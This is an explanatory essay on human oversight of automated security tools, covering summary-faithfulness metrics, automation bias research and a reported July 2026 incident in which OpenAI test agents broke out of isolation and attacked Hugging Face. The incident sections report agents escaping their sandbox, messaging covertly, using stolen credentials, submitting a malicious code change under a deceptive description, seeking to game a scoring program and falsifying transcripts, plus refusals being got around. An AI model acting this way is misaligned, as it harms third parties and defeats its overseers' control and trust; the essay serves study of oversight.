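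A faithfulness of 0.92 still leaves about one unsupported claim in every 12 or 13. The threshold is looser than the average. In the worked example, a report passes with a score of 0.83, which a report of six claims would get if one were unsupported. The score counts every unsupported claim equally, but getting the time of an event wrong may do little harm, while getting the name of the machine that the software isolated wrong may lead somebody to reconnect the wrong one.

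It also does not measure whether a report expresses appropriate doubt. A report that calls lateral movement certain and one that calls it likely could both match the same entry in the evidence. Removing the confidence instruction lowered faithfulness only from 0.92 to 0.90. The instruction may have little effect, or it may have an effect that none of the measures can detect.

### Faithful to a mistaken diagnosis

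DeepFaith checks a report against evidence from the defence system itself: the system's estimate of the attack stage, the events and timestamps it selected, the action it chose and its reason for choosing it. A high score means that the report agrees with the system's account of the incident, which may be wrong.

At 02:14 the software treated the two order-processing servers as infected. If its evidence lists 40 compromised machines, the checker counts the sentence "software isolated 40 compromised machines" as supported, but counts a correct statement that two of them were healthy as unsupported because it matches nothing in the evidence. If a colleague added two such corrections to a draft with six supported claims, faithfulness would fall to 6/8, or 0.75, and the checker would reject the draft because of corrections that made it more accurate.

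Phan and colleagues also measure the evidence coverage ratio, the share of facts in the evidence that the report reflects. In their plot, DeepFaith scores best of the four methods. This measure can't solve the problem either, because a report that repeated every item of evidence would have a perfect ratio but could still omit half of what the manager needs. The healthy state of the servers was never among the items. Finding the error would require records that the defence system hadn't already selected and interpreted.

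How often a diagnosis is wrong depends on the software. The main part of Jajodia and colleagues' study gives some idea of the error rate for language models. They had 11 models investigate 25 incidents with the usual forensic tools and answer 229 questions about what the attacker had done. The incidents came from platforms that train junior analysts, so the researchers reworded the descriptions and renamed the files to make memorised answers less likely. They also rewrote questions that gave away too much. For example, "which address scanned the network?" became a question about whether any scan had taken place.

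Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, and GPT-5 averaged 81%. But Claude answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 7% and didn't answer every question correctly in any incident.

The gap between 82% and 8 out of 25 is mostly expected, because each incident has about nine questions. If errors fell at random, a model with 82% accuracy would get nine in a row right about one time in six, or in about four of the 25 incidents. Claude did so in eight, so its errors probably cluster. Jajodia and colleagues found a cause, which is that answers often depend on earlier ones. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't analyse the PDF. A summary based on such an investigation could contain several errors that are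 consistent with each other, which would be harder to spot than an isolated one.

Most failures were also wrong answers rather than missing ones. Claude answered 11.5% of the questions incorrectly, gave up on 1.6% and ran out of turns on 5.2%. GPT-5 answered 14.9% incorrectly and almost never gave up. A reviewer can see that a question went unanswered and look into it, but a confident wrong answer goes into the summary like any other claim. Both models were also weaker on some of the facts a manager would most want. Claude correctly answered every question about how the attacker had explored the network, but only 71% of those about how the attacker first got in and 64% of those about stolen credentials. GPT-5 did better on credentials, at 86%, and slightly worse on the first break-in. The credentials figures come from only about a dozen questions, so the gap there may not mean much.

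In some ways the test was easier than real work in a SOC, because all the evidence was intact and somebody had already worked out what to ask. When the agent received all of an incident's questions at once, instead of one at a time, GPT-5's score on network captures fell from 88% to 75%. A model that has to work out the questions by itself might do worse still. GPT-5 also refused some tasks as policy violations until the team found a way around the refusals, which would be a problem during an attack. But both leading models date from 2025 and did far better than models about a year older, so their successors have probably improved further.

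The same investigation can give different results when it is run twice. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task, with settings meant to keep the output fixed. Both models were fairly stable on most tasks, but GPT-4o varied more as the tasks got harder, and a single wrong command early on could change the final answer. A manager who asked for a second summary might therefore get a different one even though nothing new had been found.

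### What a report should contain

Checking a summary's coverage requires a list of the facts it should contain, and Okada and colleagues have written much of one. They used 13 public guidelines and the 15 interviews, which yielded 337 comments, to produce 11 criteria for a good report and a checklist of several dozen questions. Some of these questions would have helped at 07:30. The checklist covers whether the report assesses the effect on operations and gives reasons for the severity, whether it identifies each machine's role and importance, and whether it shows how the evidence leads to the conclusion. The practitioners also wanted a clear verdict at the top and a list of next actions in order of priority. One complained that reports "often just list IP addresses", so recipients had to investigate again to find out what the machines were for.

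The checklist treats response actions, including containment, as optional, partly because a separate team handles them in some organisations. That makes sense when an analyst writes about an alert and someone else decides what to do, but if software has already cut off 40 machines, the report should describe that action near the beginning. An organisation that adopted the checklist for automated responses would have to add questions about what the software did, how far the action reached and what people can still undo.

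Okada and colleagues then used the checklist to test whether language models could review reports. In their system, MESSALA, one model gives a quick overall rating, another turns each checklist item into specific points to look for to produce a detailed rating, and the system combines the two. The quick rating alone was too generous, and the detailed one alone was often too harsh about small faults. One report attributed unusual traffic to maintenance work that day. The quick rating treated this explanation as sufficient, but MESSALA flagged that the report never specified which piece of work had caused which traffic.

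Okada and colleagues compared MESSALA's scores with those of experienced practitioners on 755 checklist items from 50 reports. With several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the correlation was about 0.6, which they consider fairly acceptable. If this is a linear correlation, one set of scores accounts for about 36% of the variation in the other. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. When two experienced reviewers tried the draft checklist on ten real reports, they agreed on only a little over 60% of the items.

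The 50 reports are a narrow sample. Forty came from real SOCs, and all 40 concluded that the alert was harmless. A language model wrote the other ten. MESSALA might judge reports of serious attacks just as well, but we can't tell from this experiment. MESSALA is cheap and fast enough to try. A typical report costs about four cents and takes a little over three minutes, compared with more than 30 minutes for a manager's feedback.

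MESSALA, however, reads only the report, not the logs behind it. It could point out that the 02:14 summary doesn't mention any effect on the business, which might prompt the manager to ask about the 40 machines, but it couldn't find out that two of them process orders.

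## How people judge what an automated system reports

A mistake in a summary does less harm if the reader notices it. At 07:30 the security manager could ring a colleague to ask what the 40 machines were for, and have the order-processing servers running again within minutes. But people tend to accept automated reports too readily. They also understand less about a system when they only watch it, and over time they lose the skill they need to disagree with it.

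### Following a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies research on this bias to language models that audit code. It distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. If the manager read that all 40 machines were infected and therefore kept the two servers offline, that would be an error of commission. Overlooking the lost orders because the summary didn't mention them would be an error of omission.

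Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured errors of commission in a setting outside security. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair while doing two small side tasks. Fourteen students worked by hand. The other 42 had a program that diagnosed each fault. For some, it also listed the necessary actions, and for others, it carried them out once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

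In one study, students used a program that diagnosed faults. It was right about the first 18 faults and wrong about the next one. The researchers had told the students that the program was highly reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 students who used the program followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without it, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

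Of the 18 misled students, seven hadn't checked the diagnosis, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, whereas the misled students kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. So a log showing that a reviewer opened the evidence doesn't prove that the reviewer took it in.

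Professionals make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice from an automated aid improved the pilots' decisions, but when the advice was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. In a SOC, reconnecting a server that the system has disconnected may also take extra work, such as persuading another department.

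None of this means that people are better off without automated advice. With the program, the students got nearly every ordinary fault right, compared with about 91% by hand. Suppose that the program is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, and that 57% of people reject a wrong diagnosis and find the right one, since 24 of the 42 students didn't follow it. Their overall accuracy is then:

$$A(p) = (1-p) \times 1.00 + p \times 0.57$$

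This falls below 0.91 when $p$ is greater than about 0.21, so the students would do better by hand only if the program were wrong more than about one time in five. The estimate is rough, because people probably check more carefully once they have seen a program fail. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures had a stronger effect than good experiences. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although the harm from one wrongly isolated server can outweigh the benefit of many quick diagnoses.

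*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Analysts work under these conditions in the many security operations centers (SOCs) that have more alerts than they can investigate.

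### What people lose by only watching

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control, explains why people need time to acquire it. Operators who run a process by hand remember their earlier predictions and decisions, which help them make the next decision. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has minimal information.

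The on-call analyst in the 02:14 incident is in that position. The earlier estimate allowed one minute for reading and four for deciding. If the analyst also needed 15 minutes to understand the state of the network, the servers would come back at 02:40 instead of 02:25, and the company would lose another 30 orders. Four minutes looks optimistic for somebody who was asleep, though the 15 minutes is only an illustration, because a network isn't a chemical plant.

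In a 1995 study, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task. When the automation failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions, most likely because watching the automation had made them process information passively.

People don't always pay less attention when software does more. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lorenz and others in which one program acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Its users spent more time checking the diagnoses than people whose program only gave advice, and they coped better when the automation later failed. However, they had a fixed interval in which to veto, which may partly explain the difference. The finding also doesn't apply to a nine-second incident, which leaves no time for a veto.

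Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called monitoring "an impossible task" when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, because the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

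This seems too pessimistic when applied to security managers. The manager couldn't have rechecked 40 disconnections in nine seconds, but someone can examine one of them the next morning using the logs. A manager may also have information that the software lacks, such as that the company takes orders all night. The manager can then usefully judge whether a decision was acceptable to the business, provided they know which machines were involved.

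People who oversee automated systems can also lose skill gradually. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. The first operators of an automated plant have usually run it by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors never learned to run it that way. A person also takes over mostly when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

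Manzey and colleagues found a small effect of this kind within hours. In the last part of their experiment, all the students had to work by hand. Students whose program had carried out the repairs kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than at the start, while the other assisted students had improved considerably. All the assisted groups could still diagnose faults as well as before. The students had learned the task only the day before, so the result is weak evidence about analysts with ten years' experience.

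Junior analysts in a SOC learn on the same routine alerts that software takes over. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) predicted that skills would erode until a SOC "raises a generation that relies on it [LLMs] 100%". Others in the study reported that language models helped to train new staff, and one company's onboarding had become much faster. But faster onboarding doesn't necessarily mean more learning. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

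Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or have them practice on a simulator. A SOC could have analysts investigate 20 of the day's alerts without assistance, which would take two hours at six minutes each. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

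### Reading about it afterwards

The manager at 07:30 is also at a disadvantage because they know how the night ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. A summary encourages both because it describes the action and its result together.

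Suppose the evidence available at 02:14 appeared on 100 nights. On 80 of them there is an attack, and on the other 20 an administrator is running an unusual but harmless script. The software disconnects 40 machines every time. A manager who judges by results would approve of the decision on 80 nights and condemn it on 20, even though the software made the same decision on the same evidence each time. To judge the rule, the manager would need to know about all 100 nights and how much disruption the disconnections caused on each.

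A summary can also make the action look inevitable. This one lists an attack, a disabled account, 40 disconnections and successful containment, in that order. It omits that the software could have disabled the account, isolated 38 machines and kept the order-processing servers running under closer watch. A reader who sees no alternative will probably compare the response with an attack spreading unchecked, which makes almost any containment look good.

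Containment also removes some of the evidence about whether it was necessary. The two servers were uninfected when the software cut them off and still uninfected at 07:30. The manager would see the same result whether isolation had saved them or they had never been in danger. A false alarm can look like a success for the same reason. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to check what the evidence showed about each machine before the software acted.

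The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment had to choose before they knew the outcome, so their error rate doesn't measure hindsight or outcome bias. Either bias could make the manager judge the 40 disconnections too leniently if the attack turns out to be real, or too harshly if the result is a morning of angry customers.

### What security staff report

SOC staff have complained about false alarms for years. False alarms have the opposite effect to automation bias, because people stop using a tool that is often wrong. *Trusting the Tool* calls this disuse. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier studies that link burnout to the volume of false alarms, but they also cite Kokulu and colleagues, whose interviewees didn't see false alarms as a main problem. Those interviewees complained more that managers cared about metrics while analysts cared about usable tools. An analyst could easily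 ignore a detector that raises many false alarms and still trust a fluent summary written from its output.

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, interviewed 27 security experts. Most were in senior management, so they resemble the people who read summaries more than the analysts who write them. The experts wanted AI to monitor systems, analyse large amounts of data and flag unusual cases, while people dealt with stakeholders and accounted for the organisation's circumstances in final decisions. How much autonomy they would allow depended on the task, its benefits and risks, and their trust in the AI, which depended especially on transparency.

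Thurner and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres in 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Two of the analysts disagreed about automated response. One thought it was too risky and doubted it was feasible. The other thought acting late was riskier than a language model's mistakes, and said that "if an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day.

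Hutchins made much the same case for disconnecting machines, and it has the same weakness. A locked account may run overnight jobs or belong to someone trying to stop the attack, and somebody has to learn of the mistake the next day. The two analysts' jobs may explain part of their disagreement. The one who would accept wrong lockouts works in-house, while the other works for a company that provides security to others and may have to answer to a customer for each mistake. A manager in the study described mistakes with wider effects, such as a model isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner. The manager had also seen a language model repeatedly flag the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

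Participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks that Thurner and colleagues asked about. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. They blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, fatigue and the model's plausible explanations, and some said that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with a machine. One manager said that over-reliance starts when the model works well and people skip a review because that is easier, then keep skipping it. Another participant said that experienced colleagues review and cross-check the output by hand. Both accounts may be accurate, since practice may differ between SOCs or change over time within one.

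These interviews show what staff worry about but don't measure how often they accept wrong advice. The researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list, and people who skip reviews may not say so. Analysts may also seldom ask language models for high-stakes decisions. Thurner and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts in one SOC, who mainly asked for explanations and context.

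Most participants wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But they also gave time pressure as a reason for not checking, and every extra false alarm adds to that pressure. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is a problem if, as others thought, models are most useful to junior staff.

### Testing analysts with right and wrong verdicts

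An experiment that includes wrong advice can measure how often analysts follow it, which interviews can't. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails. Of these, 56 had a queue ordered by an AI agent's verdicts and saw each verdict with a brief reason. Another 59 had the queue in the same order but saw nothing about the AI. The other 52 were the control group. The design separates the benefit of looking at the right emails first from the effect of reading a verdict.

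The researchers told the analysts who saw verdicts that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and about 95% of the time when it didn't. At those rates, an analyst who accepted ten "malicious" and fifteen "not malicious" verdicts without opening an email would expect to get fewer than three wrong, for an accuracy of 89%. The researchers made sure that the queue contained wrong verdicts of both kinds because they needed them to measure the agent's effect on trust and diligence.

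*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same participants sorted alerts with four kinds of explanation. The experiment measured accuracy, speed, trust and how often people changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. A change of mind may correct a mistake or introduce one, so its frequency means little without the accuracy figures. Higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement either, because the recommendation may be wrong.

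Research outside security suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone (*Trusting the Tool*). A link to the login record that made a server look compromised is easy to check, whereas the statement that the server's behaviour "resembles lateral movement" is hard to check and may only make the verdict more persuasive. Many participants in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted reasons and sources so that they could verify a model's output, but one warned that its citations aren't always reliable, and another that it can reason soundly and still be wrong.

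### Confidence, first judgements and contrary evidence

Showing how confident the software is could help people decide what to check. If a verdict has a probability $c$ of being right, accepting a wrong one costs $L$, and a check costs $k$ and always finds the error, then a check is worthwhile when:

$$(1-c)\,L > k$$

If a system reports a verdict with 95% confidence and checking it takes six minutes, the check is worthwhile when a wrong verdict would waste more than two hours of work. Missing an attack usually does far more damage than that, so the analyst should check even though "95%" sounds reassuring. At the same confidence, the analyst might be justified in ignoring a trivial fault.

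The case for showing confidence is that people can rely on a system appropriately only if their trust matches its reliability. But a general warning isn't enough, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' study showed, and an average accuracy doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. An accurate confidence figure for each verdict might work better. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals change analysts' decisions, especially where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

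Another remedy is to make people judge before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence from outside security that this reduces over-reliance. It could also counter hindsight, because a reviewer could read the alert as it stood at 02:14:05 and write down which machines to isolate before learning what the software did. But experienced analysts may then trust the AI too little, according to *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for investigating alerts. Bainbridge cites an older study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A SOC that took 600 actions a day would again need 60 hours of review a day if people judged every action first. It could limit this to a small sample or to actions with a large reach.

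In a third approach, ContextBuddy shows analysts the evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending an answer, so they have no verdict to defer to. This is only partly possible after an automated response, because the software has already acted on its verdict, which is hard to hide when 40 machines are disconnected. A summary could still include the evidence against the verdict, such as the lack of any suspicious program on the order-processing servers.

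The 11 students who opened all the contradictory readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis are a reason not to expect too much from this. But they had to find the contradiction themselves, whereas a summary could state that "two of the 40 machines showed no sign of infection". That would be much harder to miss than a reading on one of several screens, but the program writing the summary would need evidence that the detection software hadn't already discarded. Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants proposed having a second language model look for the first one's mistakes. It would not get tired, but it might also accept what it is given too readily. *Trusting the Tool* investigates this possibility in models that audit code.

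## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the open internet. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each later tried to work out what the agents had done, and all of them had more records than anyone could read.

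People cut the attackers off in this case, whereas software did so in the 02:14 incident, so this case is weak evidence about how to oversee a defence that acts alone. It is better evidence about how much people can learn from records of this size. A defensive agent that took thousands of actions over a weekend would leave its overseers with a similarly large record to understand.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. The company recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The count includes the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment and their preparations elsewhere. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026),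 so a reader has to pick out the ones that got the agents further. The agents reached some records of customers' search queries and five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models and datasets.

### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data. According to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the correlation of several such signals flagged the compromise. The software detected the attack but didn't page a responder in time.

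Two accounts of the reason for the delay differ slightly. Miggo, a security vendor, reports that the software correctly combined ambiguous signals into one alert but didn't rate it critical enough to page the on-call team. noze, an IT services firm, agrees about the rating in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* but says that nothing connected the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Miggo's version better, although the software may have made the connection late. In either case, the delay came between detection and notification, so a faster detector would not have removed it.

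The delay mattered because the busiest part of the attack fell on a weekend. By noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the recovered actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. At 22:43 UTC on Saturday, the agents used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several internal clusters (groups of servers). Hugging Face's security team cut off their access on Monday, and the last recovered action came at 14:14 that day, so the agents may have had administrator access for as long as 39 and a half hours. If the software raised its alert on Saturday evening, an on-call analyst who took an hour to respond could still have ended the attack about a day and a half sooner.

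That is a much longer window than the 29-minute breakout time in CrowdStrike's figures would suggest. The agents moved fast once they had a way in, but for most of the weekend a person could still have limited what they did next.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This will help only if the software rates the next such alert as high-severity, which it failed to do in July.

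Hugging Face understood the attack in stages. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company said it had detected the attack "earlier this week". It had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials, but it didn't yet know which model had driven the attack or whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. It answered the question about data in the timeline 11 days later. Both documents were accurate as far as the company knew, but someone who read only the first wouldn't have learned whether the agents had reached customer data, which is probably what a customer would ask first.

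### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents. It described the sequence of events in August at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates from that talk.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the attack. Agents had been leaving messages for each other in an internal store of software packages since May, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. On 4 July their activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the credentials they had obtained, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw they had used. Four days later, agents found another way to communicate through the same store.

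When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI traced a separate attack on its own systems to the agents in its cybersecurity tests. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

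OpenAI had a fuller record throughout, because its transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning, including passages where agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, although it had no access to that reasoning and didn't know whose model it was dealing with. OpenAI's transcripts would have largely met CSET's auditability aim, that a system should archive its decisions and the reasons for them, but they made no difference for more than a week because nobody had read the relevant ones.

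In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. It had switched off certain safeguards for the test so that the results would reflect the models' full capabilities. The argument is plausible, but it addresses only detection, and Hugging Face also had software that recognised the attack. Somebody would still have had to receive the monitor's alert and act on it.

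### Rebuilding the attack from logs

Hugging Face ran language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, which seems believable. A person who spent one minute on each of the 6,280 clusters would need about 105 hours, or 13 eight-hour shifts, not counting the time to decode files. The disclosure doesn't describe how anyone checked the models' work, so its accuracy is harder to judge than the time saved.

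The team first tried commercial models, but they refused because the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. GPT-5 also refused some forensic tasks in Jajodia and colleagues' study, so a company that relies on a hosted model to explain incidents may lose those explanations during a serious attack.

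The reconstruction also depended on evidence that a victim wouldn't normally have. The agents had run the attack from another organisation's machine, and while stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and later matched them with its own. The figure of 17,600 therefore covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the true number may be higher.

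Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encoded it. noze reports that a simple search found only 25% of the stolen secrets, such as keys and passwords, and that decoding the data recovered four times as many. A summary written after the first search could have been perfectly faithful with a coverage of only 0.25. A manager who relied on it would have replaced a quarter of the secrets and left the rest usable.

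Short accounts of the attack differ on basic facts. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) summarises a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which had input from Hugging Face. The review describes about four days of activity, with two days of reconnaissance, one quiet day and an intense final day. In noze's daily counts, taken from the technical timeline, the quiet day was the second of five and the most intense was the third. According to the review, the agents took three partial datasets, whereas the timeline lists five that they accessed. The reviewers may have counted only some of the activity, or may have worked from earlier information. Someone who read only one of these summaries couldn't tell that the accounts differ.

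Outsiders could check only a small part of Hugging Face's account. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, a threat intelligence team describes copying 510 files that the agents had stored in two public places. The agents uploaded these files over less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The article points out that the published accounts were also reconstructed from what the logs retained. noze also objects that the timeline is the victim's own report and that no independent forensic examination has confirmed it.

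### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the attack from the company's side. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

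They had planned to visit for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their early drafts. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board itself. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

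The investigators say the transcripts are often many millions of tokens each. The estimates below assume only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. This reading speed and the others are also assumptions.

| Material | Time per item | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 transcripts | 50 hours | 65,000 hours |
| 63,000 messages from the board, without the files | 10 seconds | 175 hours |
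| 1,000 pages of machine analysis | 3 minutes | 50 hours |

Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, enough to read about three of the 1,300 transcripts, or most of the messages and nothing else. One person would need about 36 working years to read all the transcripts. Understanding what the agents meant would take longer still, since it was often unclear even to the investigators.

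The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often delegated parts of the work to other agents. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle for models to read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in a little over three minutes. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading a thousand of those pages would have taken a third of the investigators' total working time, so even the summaries were too long to read with much care. Wijk and colleagues add that these reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

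### What the transcripts added

Despite these problems, the transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring program worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to make the program pass them anyway. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable, since the agents did take datasets of solutions, but its logs could not show why they took them.

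The transcripts show that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply more than a day before its team cut off the agents on 13 July. A large share of the agents had stopped running around the start of 12 July, including all of the central coordinators the investigators identified, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at once. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach by itself. Somebody who read only that account would naturally credit the defenders with the whole decline.

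### Errors in the machine analysis

Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the errors in their investigation. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't realise this for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mistakes like these are dangerous because a chart with missing data looks as finished as a complete one. The investigators expect that there are further errors they haven't caught.

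A third error concerned judgement. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change an innocent description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. Such an account could easily pass DeepFaith's check, because it may contain no false statement, but it would still mislead the reader about what happened.

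The investigators then asked another analysis agent to review the episode. It suggested that the first agent might have *overstated* the problem, since the attacking agent had obtained approval from other agents on the message board. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had proposed this kind of second check, but here it made the account worse. This was a single case, but Wijk and colleagues noticed more generally that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that their report may be too charitable to the attackers, or may make them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

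GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved were running it, and the rest ran an internal research model that the investigators couldn't question. So the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to describe, among other things, the misconduct of other copies of itself. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

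The human investigators also had a misunderstanding that lasted until their third visit. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had done much to organise the others. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would not have corrected this mistake.

### Checks on a record nobody could read

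In their most useful check, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so they estimate that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity.

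A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose. If 3% of the messages had come from agents outside the dataset, a random sample would contain none of them only about 5% of the time:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

The sample would not need to be larger if there were ten times as many messages, so this kind of check is practical for records of almost any length. But it measures only whether the records are complete. All 100 messages could match a transcript even if the analysis agents had misunderstood every one. The sample also came only from the main message board, although the agents had communicated in other places too. The investigators believe those places carried a small minority of the traffic.

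The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the team estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read selected excerpts itself. The excerpts were the hardest part, because a few lines of an agent's reasoning often made no sense without much of the surrounding text. The team says that in practice it had to defer to the analysis agents to a substantial extent.

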